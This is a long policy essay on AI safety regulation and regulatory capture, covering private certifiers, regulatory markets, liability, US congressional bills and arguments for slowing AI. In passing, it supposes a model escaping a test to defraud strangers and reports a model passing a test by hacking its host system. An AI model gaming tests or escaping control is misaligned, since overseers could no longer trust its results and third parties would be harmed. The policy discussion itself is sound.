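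## The case for AI rules built to resist capture

Some writers accept most of the public choice critique of regulators and still want AI safety rules. They see an agency's likely failures as a reason to write the rule differently, because doing nothing also has downsides. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, has developed one of the most detailed plans of this kind. He is not enthusiastic about regulation. He opposed California's first major AI safety bill in 2024 and was a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025.

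### Ball's objection to a single regulator

In the 2025 paper that set out his plan, Ball grants that officials often defer to the companies they regulate, because the companies know more. But he expects at least as much trouble from other industries. AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies, which are among the best-organised groups in American politics. An agency with general power over AI would give all of them one place to lobby. They might ask it, for example, to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts in the open, and that a supposedly technical agency would let them avoid doing so.

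This is Olson's logic applied to the industries that AI might displace. It implies slower adoption and higher prices, much like the effects of the licensing boards Stigler described, but it doesn't imply that the agency would be bad at preventing a catastrophe. Ball's practical objections bear more directly on safety. Governments are slow to adopt new technology, and he doubts that anyone can oversee AI without using it. Congress also underfunds agencies whose work it supports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips, has support from both parties, but it has too little money and its computers are outdated.

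Ball also asks why people who distrust monopolies elsewhere take it for granted that the government should have a monopoly on regulation.

### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball proposes several private regulators that compete with one another. A legislature would create a commission of officials and outside experts to license private bodies that could show technical skill and independence from the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards and audit its developers once a year.

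Joining would be voluntary. A developer that joined and passed would get a "safe harbor", meaning protection from tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful injury or loss) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it broke its certifier's standards. It would also remain liable for its own use of a model, so if its model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers, it would still have to pay them.

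The obvious danger is that developers will choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's safeguard is collective punishment. If companies A and B both pick a lax certifier and B's model then causes a major accident, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence. A would lose its protection as well, so it has a reason to avoid lax certifiers. The threat works best when no certifier is very large. If four of the five biggest developers used the same one, revoking its licence would immediately expose most of the industry to lawsuits, and the commissioners would face enormous pressure not to do it.

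Interest groups can lobby the commission too, so Ball would give it little that they would want. It could grant and revoke licences and investigate misconduct, but it would have no broad power to make rules, and it would judge applicants only on their technical ability. It would have no favours to grant like the import quotas Stigler described.

The voluntary part of the plan is harder to defend for catastrophes. A developer gains from the safe harbour only if it would otherwise have to pay damages. For everyday fraud and hacking, those could amount to billions of dollars. Covering a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway adds little to the protection's value. Developers would therefore enrol mainly to avoid liability for ordinary harms, and a reckless company with few assets might not enrol at all. Ball offers a variant in which the protection weakens or ends above a threshold,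 such as $500 million of property damage. This would keep the threat of lawsuits for the worst cases but make enrolling less attractive.

### How Ball's view of catastrophe developed

Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that working at the White House had taught him to see government as risk management. He thought government was best placed to handle very unlikely but very bad events, or "tail risks", and said one could well argue that markets, insurance and liability would not deal with them efficiently. Impressed by the new reasoning models, he had also come to support SB 53, the 2025 successor to the California bill he had opposed. But he still warned against large steps, because early rules are hard to undo. For example, a law aimed at rogue AI might restrict openly published models, which might turn out to be the best protection against a few companies holding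 too much power.

In 2026 he was more explicit about which catastrophes he feared. In a discussion on his blog, Hyperdimensional, he defended his scepticism about existential risk to a reader he addressed as "Congressman Beyer". He said that alignment work had gone better than many researchers expected a decade ago, and that greater intelligence brings very high but not unlimited returns. He also made the Hayekian argument that people can limit what any one AI agent knows, because companies that use agents will insist on keeping their data from rivals. He made an exception for biology, where he found it plausible that an AI could design a weapon capable of wiping out humanity, and he supported strong biosecurity protections. The exception is important because much of what a weapon-maker would need is already in published research, which contracts between companies don't keep from an AI.

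Ball's 2025 paper includes giving models to the government for national security tests among the practices a good system would encourage, but it does not make release depend on an official's approval. In the 2026 discussion, a reader worried about a forthcoming White House order on pre-release review credited Ball's essay with warning about acting too early and about capture by the national security agencies. The order President Trump signed soon afterwards made the reviews voluntary, according to Roll Call.

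### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of his plan from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who first circulated their idea in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes compulsory enrolment, with every developer required to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Governments would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license regulators that could show they meet them. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because one that missed the government's targets would lose its licence.

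Their main example for advanced AI is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government would first announce a date by which every developer of such models must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks a model to find out what harm it can be made to do. An expert group would then license companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model does not make it easier for terrorists to produce dangerous toxins. The group would rely largely on judgement at first and add more specific requirements as it learned which tests worked.

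Compulsory enrolment removes the main weakness of Ball's plan, since a reckless company can't stay outside, but companies still pay their regulators. Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into bonds paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. Critics later accused the agencies of handing out top grades to keep the business, and many of the bonds collapsed. Hadfield and Clark themselves point out that the agencies were shielded from liability and had no formal government oversight. They draw a similar lesson from Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, where the Federal Aviation Administration had relied on the company to certify much of its own work and had too little money to check it. They conclude that private regulators work only if a government pays for close supervision and is willing to revoke licences.

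A government can supervise private regulators more easily when results are visible. If one regulator's self-driving cars crash twice as often as another's, the government will soon know. Catastrophes are too rare for that kind of comparison. Suppose careful oversight keeps the chance of one at 0.1% a year, and lax oversight lets it rise to 1%. The lax regulator would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99% for the careful one. The government would have to judge regulators by the quality of their tests, which requires much of the expertise it was hoping to buy from the private sector.

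The small number of developers is another difficulty. Hadfield and Clark argue that a government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But they accept that competition among regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), puts the number of leading AI developers at roughly five, and argues that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch. With five developers, private regulators save the government little supervision, and a regulator with two clients has a strong financial reason not to fail either. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for the thousands of companies that use AI in hiring or banking than for the few that could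 cause a catastrophe.

Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) responds to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. They argue that FINRA functions only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Hadfield and Clark would probably agree about the supervision. The two pairs still disagree over whether adding a private layer to a competent agency is worth the risk of capture.

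### Better tools and the same incentives

Ball, Hadfield and Clark all expect AI to make regulation much better, for example by writing tests automatically and monitoring companies continuously. The economist James Broughel doubts that better tools are enough. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), he replies to the legal scholar Nick Caputo, who had argued that AI could help government agencies perceive, reason and decide. Broughel says Caputo described what agencies can produce but left out what their officials are trying to achieve. If officials' incentives stay the same, he expects them to use AI to do more and to produce better-looking justifications for decisions they would have made anyway.

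His example is the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and anyone may comment. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 government offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive change in their rules. A detailed comment used to take expertise and money to write, so it showed that the sender had a stake in the rule and probably had something useful to say. AI can write an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing. Even before generative AI, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of the net neutrality rules were fabricated, according to New York's attorney general. If agencies respond by discounting all comments, people with real knowledge will stop writing them.

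Broughel's argument about agencies in general applies readily to an AI safety agency. Suppose new tools let the agency run 10,000 tests on a model instead of 100. An official who fears being blamed for an accident can find a worrying result among the 10,000 and delay the release, while one who fears angering a powerful company can cite the 9,990 reassuring results.

The argument is weaker where the obstacle is ignorance. Better tests will help an official who wants to stop a dangerous model but can't tell which models are dangerous. Caputo replied that Congress, the courts and the public could also use AI to check what agencies do, which would change the agencies' incentives too. Private regulators have different incentives from officials, but Broughel's point also applies to them, because a certifier that wants to keep its clients will use better tools to reassure them.

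### Furman's six principles

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, would rather leave any necessary new AI rules to the agencies that already oversee medicines, aircraft or stock trading than create a new regulator. In *Regulating AI*, he says that regulators should weigh the benefits of AI against its risks, counting the cancer deaths and car accidents that a delay would cause. They should compare AI with fallible humans, not with perfection. Furman would not even require AI to match human performance, because technologies such as self-driving cars are convenient and have more room to improve than people do. He also wants to remove existing obstacles, such as slow permits for data centres and conflicting state laws. He warns against rules that protect established companies from competition, and says that "tech giants" promoting regulation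 should raise red flags. To deal with lost jobs and inequality, he would use training, wage subsidies and taxes instead of rules on AI.

These principles suit AI as a component of other products. The Food and Drug Administration knows far more about medical devices than a general AI agency would, and a company seeking favours would have to lobby a dozen agencies instead of one. But no existing agency has the job of stopping the release of a general-purpose model that helps someone make a pathogen, because such a model falls outside categories like medical devices, aircraft and stock trades. Officials who want to avoid blame also have a strong reason to say that another agency is responsible.

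Furman also wants regulators to judge outputs and consequences instead of methods, which usually means waiting until the consequences have occurred. Human performance is also a poor standard for judging catastrophic risk. An inspector can compare a self-driving car's crash rate with a human driver's, but there is no human equivalent of a million copies of an AI system making the same mistake at once.

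Furman's first principle is to weigh risks in full, but his own examples are all harms from holding AI back: slower cancer research, missing digital tutors, more road deaths and delayed batteries. He refers to "legitimate concerns around safety" but does not estimate how likely or how harmful a catastrophe would be. His principle would support strict rules if the risk were large enough.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

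A government could make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of telling them what to do. Each developer would then look for the cheapest precautions that work, so officials would not need to know which ones do. This is a considerable advantage over an agency for anyone who accepts Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge.

Liability alone fails when a company can't pay for the damage it causes. A start-up with $20 million in assets that might cause $1 billion of damage risks only its $20 million. Compulsory insurance can fix this. If the law made the start-up carry $1 billion of cover, and it had a 2% chance each year of causing that much damage, an insurer would have to charge at least $20 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would save the start-up about $10 million a year in premiums. Because the insurer would have to pay for an accident, it would also have good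 reason to inspect the company properly, unlike a certifier that can keep collecting fees from a careless client until something goes wrong.

Ball doubts that courts would apply liability sensibly to misuse. By the 1980s, broad American liability rules had caused a panic in the insurance market, and vaccine and aeroplane makers, day-care providers and town governments could not find or afford cover. Only about half of tort payouts reach the victims. Ball also compares AI to the telephone network, since nobody sues the phone company when a criminal uses a phone to commit fraud. The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer can train its model to refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, while a phone company can't stop a caller from explaining it.

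The bigger problem is that courts can't collect full damages after a catastrophe, or any damages if it kills everyone. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 billion a year. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $5 billion a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. Insurance barely helps, because an insurer also goes bankrupt once claims exceed its capital.

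Courts could partly close this gap by awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that might have become much worse. If a model helped a terrorist kill ten people, its developer might then pay as though it had risked killing a million. This would work if catastrophes usually came after smaller accidents with the same cause, but developers would not be charged for the risk of a disaster that came without such warnings. Liability with compulsory insurance is therefore a good alternative to an agency for harms that somebody can pay for. For larger harms, only a rule that applies before the accident can change what a developer does.

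### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
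|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards |

The MONITOR Act lets an official stop a model by not approving it, while the FRONTIER Act requires the government to act to block one, which makes quiet pressure harder. But without a binding standard, a power to block dangerous models leaves officials a lot of room to decide what counts as dangerous. A precise definition would narrow that room. The July version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, as a single incident that kills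 or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An official would struggle to apply that definition to a chatbot's opinion on an election.

The SAFE AI Act would give officials the widest powers. The government could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could start issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. This delay adds to officials' discretion, because they could stop a company before the standards meant to guide them were in force.

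The government has already restricted AI models without these powers. In June 2026, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Demsetz's fair comparison is therefore between a bill's written powers and the unwritten ones officials were using in 2026. An approval law with deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal could leave officials with less discretion than they have now.

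The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered only developers that spend heavily on AI research, which its sponsors said would spare smaller innovators (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Such a threshold protects well against capture by large companies, but it may miss dangerous models. Ball estimated in 2025 that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, two years from now a company far below the threshold could spend $10 million to match a model that costs $1 billion to develop today.

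Approval delays under the MONITOR Act could keep out newcomers. If approval takes three months, an established company can keep selling its previous model, while a start-up that spends $50 million a month and has nothing else to sell loses $150 million. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Furman treats such clamoring as a warning sign.

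The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth could protect the leading company even more effectively. If the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability, its rival scores 60, and neither may improve by more than 20% a year, the rival can never catch up. A ceiling on capability itself would slow the leader but still let others catch up.

Private verification can make it hard to hold anyone to account. If a verifier clears a model that later causes serious harm, the developer can blame the verifier, and the verifier can blame the standards. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts both carry this risk. Verifiers may also start to lobby for their own interests. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Freedman welcomed the July bill as a step towards a "competitive market of independent verifiers".

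The SAFE AI Act is clearer about responsibility. Government employees would do the testing, so voters would know whom to blame, although federal agencies are largely immune from lawsuits over such judgements. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This matches a distinction in Ball's plan, which protects developers when customers misuse a model but not when a model escapes the developer's control. A company would therefore still have money at stake after an official approved its model, at least for accidents it could afford to pay for.

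None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The federal regulator would therefore face some competition, since it could not stop California from demanding more even if it were captured, but the tollbooth problem that McLaughlin described would remain. Illinois has passed a law that will make leading developers hire independent auditors, and California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. The White House has moved even faster, giving developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, so developers will choose auditors before Congress has decided who should license them or who could revoke their licences.

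## The case that the size of the risk outweighs government failure

Many people who want AI safety rules share the economists' low opinion of regulators. Daniel Kokotajlo made this point in the discussion of *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, complaining that Tabarrok had explained government failure to people who already knew about it. He wrote that they accept that regulation often goes wrong but think worlds without rules on human-level AI are "even more doomed". He compared such rules to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it.

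Richard Ngo doubted that these people had thought about the problem for long. He had seen very little writing on how regulatory capture might make an AI catastrophe more likely. The commenter Orpheus16 replied that nearly all serious AI policy people could at least name the obvious dangers, such as governments being worse than companies at alignment. Ngo said he meant papers, talks or even blog posts, not brainstorming. Kokotajlo recalled telling Ngo that capture was the most likely outcome, and that this had made him question whether his own work was helping. Some advocates took the objection seriously, but nobody in the exchange cited a published answer to it.

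Ngo also quoted a warning from Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, that people who think everything is doomed should be especially careful not to make things worse, because their best hope is that they are wrong. Suppose a pessimist is 70% sure that the risk of catastrophe is 99% and that a strict rule would lower it only to 98%. The pessimist gives the other 30% to a more optimistic view, on which the risk is 5% and a bungled rule would raise it to 15%. On average the rule adds 2.3 percentage points of risk (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1), so even this pessimist should oppose it. If the rule would instead lower the risk from 80% to 70% on the pessimistic view, it would remove 4 points on average, and the pessimist should support it. A high risk therefore doesn't justify a rule unless the rule would reduce it by a fair amount. Kokotajlo said he did not want more AI regulation in general, only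 targeted rules that he thought would work.

Tabarrok had also posted his essay on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. A commenter called tlevin said that *AI Regulation is Unsafe* showed only that governments regulate badly by default, while its title implied that campaigning for any particular rule does harm. Tlevin argued that to support the title's claim, Tabarrok would have to prove that failures like the National Environmental Policy Act are more common than successes, or more relevant to AI. Tlevin's list of successes included the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals.

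Another commenter, Mjreard, argued that people who supported Germany's investment in solar research in the early 2000s did not have to support its restrictions on nuclear power too. Without those supporters, Germany would have had the same bad energy policy without the solar research. Tabarrok called this fair but replied that campaigners spread fear of AI, which other people can use to promote bad laws. That harm is greatest when few people are worried. Once the public wants more oversight anyway, campaigners who keep quiet let other people write the laws.

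### Uncertainty and safety

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Cowen's claim that nobody can foresee what AI will do. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), he accused Cowen of arguing that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless just because they had no idea what it was going to do.

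Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's argument. Cowen may have meant that things hardly ever kill all of humanity, so the risk is low unless someone proves otherwise. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the birth of agriculture, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also counted about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species had replaced an earlier one, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, and Cowen had not given one. Or he may have meant that extinction is unlikely because it is only one of many possible futures. But anyone can make it look even less likely by splitting the good outcomes into smaller ones, such as aliens who want to trade with humans, study them or convert them.

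Alexander made a similar mistake when he wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone who knows nothing about whether AI will kill everyone, enslave everyone or do neither can't give 50% to all three. Pure ignorance supports neither Cowen's "distant possibility" nor an even chance, so people have to argue about how advanced AI is likely to behave. Ignorance doesn't support a safety rule either, since the rule's effects may be just as hard to foresee.

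Cowen later challenged people who worry about AI to make forecasts that investors could use. The political columnist Matthew Yglesias replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (September 2026) that they had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it had paid off. This advice is consistent with their worry, because someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful should expect AI companies to make a lot of money before any disaster, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

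### The 1939 comparison

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the state's first major AI safety bill. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had supported the bill, wrote in *Sad times for AI safety* that society could not leave AI to the free market, just as it could not have left thermonuclear weapons to it. Some readers objected that nobody had shown AI to be dangerous. Aaronson replied that someone who assessed nuclear energy in 1939 only by the harm it had already done would have found a few cases of radiation poisoning and concluded that controls on enriched uranium were a hysterical overreaction.

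Two readers thought this unfair to the physicists. Hyman Rosen said they already had solid scientific support for the idea of a bomb in 1939, and Opt said they had equations that predicted the size of the explosion. Aaronson answered that decent estimates of a bomb's power came only around 1943. Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt suggested that a bomb could destroy a port but would be too heavy for an aeroplane. People had to decide whether to act on a theory that correctly predicted the danger but got important details wrong.

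Researchers have less theory to guide them on AI. Aaronson pointed out that models had kept improving as developers gave them more computing power and data, and that OpenAI's o1 had recently passed a test by hacking the system that ran it. He conceded that nobody could calculate how much smarter the models would become, but he did not find that reassuring.

The comparison also partly supports Tabarrok. Einstein's letter was correct about the danger, and the US government responded by building the bomb. Rosen noted that the concern had not stopped research on nuclear weapons. A warning about AI could likewise persuade a government that the technology is too important to leave to anyone else.

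### Arguing about the risk itself

Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, asked sceptics to explain why they doubt the danger instead of calling the people who worry about it weird. He agreed that many of them are eccentric. Ten years ago, superintelligence seemed so far-fetched that only an eccentric would have built a career around it. The same people showed a lot of foresight about technology and business, and some became very rich. Their warnings are therefore worth hearing, but someone who was right about how fast AI would advance could still be wrong about what governments would do with it.

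He also explained why the public had been slow to believe the warnings. Most people assume that anyone who really thought AI might kill everyone would stop building it, so when the head of an AI company talks about extinction, they suspect marketing or an attempt at regulatory capture. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a senior employee at Anthropic, quit over the risk of extinction, and his resignation became national news. Recent security incidents, including a breach at Hugging Face, had already made the danger feel more real. In Yandle's terms, Coxon was plainly a Baptist, but his sincerity does not show how large the risk is.

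### One dial of progress

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with free-market economists about most issues other than AI. In *AI #132 Part 2*, he dismisses an article by the head of the Cato Institute as a standard set of complaints about regulation, but grants that such complaints are "mostly correct" in most contexts. In *The Dial of Progress* (2023), he tries to explain why Cowen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, both of whom he admires, made arguments about AI that he considered bizarrely poor.

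His theory is that they see a single dial for progress of every kind. Turning it up brings more housing, energy and medicine, and turning it down brings stagnation. Ideally, society would turn it up for everything except technologies that could kill everyone, but people who believe in the dial think politics is too crude for exceptions. In their view, any call for caution about AI encourages caution about everything, and the resulting AI rules protect insiders, restrict ordinary uses and miss the danger. This gives them a reason to dismiss the risk in public, whatever they think of it in private.

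Mowshowitz was guessing at his opponents' motives, which is weak evidence of what they think. But people could test one part of the theory, the claim that caution in one area spreads to others. He thought this claim was partly true. During the Covid-19 pandemic, most of the argument was between people who wanted more restrictions and people who wanted fewer, but those who cared about details still improved the rules on masks and outdoor activities.

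David Mathers made a related objection to Tabarrok on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that the "amount of government" isn't a single quantity, because a government can leave private developers alone and still spend heavily on military AI. Yglesias's *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy* rejects the other half of the theory. It argues that technology has improved human life enormously on the whole, but that it doesn't follow that every technology does so.

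### Slowness as a benefit

Alexander ended his reply to Cowen by joking that American society, which is superbly designed for strangling innovation, has finally met a problem that calls for obstructionists and overactive regulators. The serious argument behind the joke is that regulators' tendency to cause delay, usually a complaint against them, is a reason to want them for AI. Delaying most products, such as a new drug, deprives people of something useful, but delaying a product that might kill everyone gives researchers time to find the fault first. Delay also takes little skill, since an official who doesn't understand AI can still lose an application or ask for another form.

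One participant in the forum discussion *An upcoming US Supreme Court case may impede AI governance* suggested that an agency might claim powers over AI that Congress had never given it, and that the courts might need years to stop it, which "buys us the time we need". The participant also called this "horribly undemocratic". A government that routinely acted this way would be hard to trust on other matters.

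Delaying AI helps only if it slows safety research less than it slows AI development. Suppose a dangerous system is four years away and researchers need six years to learn how to control it. A rule that halves the speed of AI development gives them eight years, which is enough. But safety researchers often need the newest models for their experiments. If the rule halves their speed too, they will have finished only two-thirds of the work when the dangerous system arrives, the same as without the rule. A rule that slows careful developers more than reckless ones could even raise the risk.

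AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argued early on for delay. Many people who feared a dangerous AI had planned to build a safer one first, and the essay suggested trying not to build such machines at all, at least while nobody knew how dangerous they were. Alexander also came to favour a slowdown, which he thinks could usefully last a decade or two, but not 50 years. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he calls preventing technological progress "one of the worst possible bets" historically, since it leads to avoidable poverty and death. A long delay also gives international agreements time to collapse and lets cheaper chips put dangerous AI within more people's reach. Meanwhile, the world stays exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help to prevent.

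### Regulating the wrong things

The best answer to the argument for slowness also came from the forum discussion about the Supreme Court. The case concerned whether judges should defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, a practice the Court ended in 2024. NickGabs, whose post started the discussion, thought ending it would probably be good for many overregulated industries but could be bad for AI, where expert officials would need room to act. Someone asked why officials who regulate other industries incompetently would do better with AI. Another participant suggested they might not need to do better, because too much regulation of AI is better than too little.

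One commenter replied that governments "don't consistently over-regulate. They consistently regulate poorly." The commenter said that they crack down on illegal skateboarding but not on shoplifting, and predicted that AI regulation would produce many rules about bias and almost nothing to stop an AI from killing people. A second participant objected that shoplifting is still a crime and police do make arrests for it, but accepted that governments often have the wrong priorities. Others offered better examples. Regulators may be too strict about pesticides while ignoring microplastics, and the Federal Aviation Administration had required the rocket company SpaceX to prepare a historical report on events of the Mexican War and the Civil War.

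An AI law that regulated too much would slow the dangerous work along with everything else, but one that regulated the wrong things might not slow the dangerous work at all. Suppose Congress made it very costly to use AI for screening job applicants but left the training of the largest models alone. Employers and applicants would lose a useful tool, and the risk of catastrophe would stay the same. It might even grow if engineers and chips moved from hiring software to the exempt research. A larger risk would not strengthen the case for such a law, just as a sicker patient in Kokotajlo's surgery comparison would have no more reason to agree to an operation on the wrong organ.

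Supporters of AI safety rules concede much of this. Kokotajlo feared in 2024 that the favoured approach, in which developers test their models and fix the problems they find, would end up as a "selective pause" that spared the big companies that most needed stopping. He said this worry was part of why he left OpenAI.

But governments sometimes choose the right target. Mathers noted that the Biden administration had recruited Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, for a top post at its AI safety institute. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the British equivalent, said it was studying misalignment as well as misuse, though he called the situation "contingent and precious". Neither institute could block a model's release. The three main bills in Congress in December 2026 would give officials that power. This suggests that legislators had begun to take the risk of catastrophe seriously,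 but none of the bills had become law.

### Finding a rule that survives politics

People who make this case therefore need to name a rule, explain how it would lower the risk, and give a reason to think it would still work after lobbyists and officials had influenced it. Opt, who opposed the Californian bill, suggested a rule under which regulators would test whether a model makes it much easier for terrorists to create dangerous viruses. If it did, severe restrictions fixed in advance would begin automatically. Officials would have little discretion, although companies would still lobby over the design of the test.

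Kokotajlo and his group, the AI Futures Project, have a far more ambitious plan. Their 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he calls it the least bad plan he knows of. Each country would register its AI chips, move them into secure data centres and let the other's inspectors check how the chips were used. The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step, pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts, and spend about ten years using those systems to solve alignment.

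Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, defends its domestic rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, much as American drug factories and pharmacies do for the sedative Xanax. He guesses that this would raise chip prices by a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year, so falling prices would offset a 5% increase in less than two months. Because advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and only a few factories make them, the plan also avoids the worst of the targeting problem and would barely affect a school that uses an AI tutor.

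Alexander admits that the plan has other drawbacks, including a ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The plan would require developers to publish the research behind their models, to stop a few companies from gaining too much power. He worries that a less idealistic government would pass the ban without this requirement. Olson's logic suggests he is right to worry. Companies that keep their models private would gain from the ban, while every leading developer would fight a law that gave its methods to competitors.

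The scenario does not solve this problem, because it assumes that the American government makes only good choices. Its inspections are designed on the assumption that China would cheat, but it does not apply the same suspicion to Congress, the White House or the companies that lobby them, which is where public choice theorists would start.

Of Kokotajlo's simpler proposals, the stronger one is less likely to become law. He said in 2024 that a plain pause was appealing because it would be harder to capture than a more complicated rule, since a law with no exemptions gives lobbyists less to influence. But he did not expect a pause, because the companies were too powerful. Congress could more easily require developers to publish the goals and limits their models are supposed to have, along with evidence that the models have them. Outside experts could then expose a weak safety case, but such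 a law would not stop a company from going ahead anyway.

Alexander does not expect any government to adopt Plan A soon. He cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when people turn to whatever plausible plan is ready. A plan can become possible quickly. American freight deregulation was politically hopeless in 1971 and became law within a decade. But legislators in a hurry may pass only the parts that powerful companies like.

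## Whether economics training produces distrust of regulation

Economists who expect AI safety rules to go wrong often say much the same about rules for banks, medicines and housing. They may have learned this distrust as students. Comparing economists with other people can't show whether they did, because people who already like markets may be more likely to study economics. A better test would be to teach economics to people already established in another profession, then observe how they treated regulators.

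### An economics course for federal judges

Something close to that test took place in the United States. In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne founded the Economics Institute for Federal Judges, an intensive two-to-three-week course funded mostly by businesses and conservative foundations. Almost half of all federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) measures how the course changed their rulings.

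They compared each judge's votes before and after the course with those of other judges on the same court in the same years. Suppose a judge voted against regulators in 40% of cases before the course and 55% afterwards, while colleagues who did not attend went from 40% to 45%. They would attribute 10 of the 15 percentage points to the course. American appeals courts assign cases roughly at random to panels of three judges, so judges who had taken the course should not have heard weaker cases from agencies than their colleagues did.

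After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences. In a 2019 draft, Ash and colleagues estimated that attending made an appeals judge about 10 percentage points more likely to vote against a labour or environmental agency (with a margin of error from about 4 to 16 points). With extra controls for party, birth cohort and earlier career, the estimates ranged from 9 to 17 points. Judges also became about 8 points more likely to vote against the tax authority, though that estimate is barely statistically significant.

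The draft shows no sign that judges who took the course were already turning against regulators in the years before they attended. If anything, they were drifting slightly the other way. The course was also popular with judges of all backgrounds, and places went to whoever applied first. Stronger evidence comes from judges who had never attended. Those who happened to share a panel with a graduate used more economic language in their next opinions and ruled against agencies more often. Sitting with a graduate on a *later* panel made no difference to earlier opinions, as one would expect if the graduates caused the change.

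This is good evidence that a few weeks of teaching can change, for years, how powerful people treat regulators. Its implications for economics depend on what Manne's lecturers taught.

### What the judges learned

The lecturers included Paul Samuelson, the best-known liberal economist of his generation, as well as Milton Friedman and Harold Demsetz. But George Priest, a law professor who often took part, recalled that Manne kept the liberals to safe subjects, and wrote that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". According to a former director, Samuelson usually talked about personal investment, and the labour economist Orley Ashenfelter talked about using climate to predict the quality of wine.

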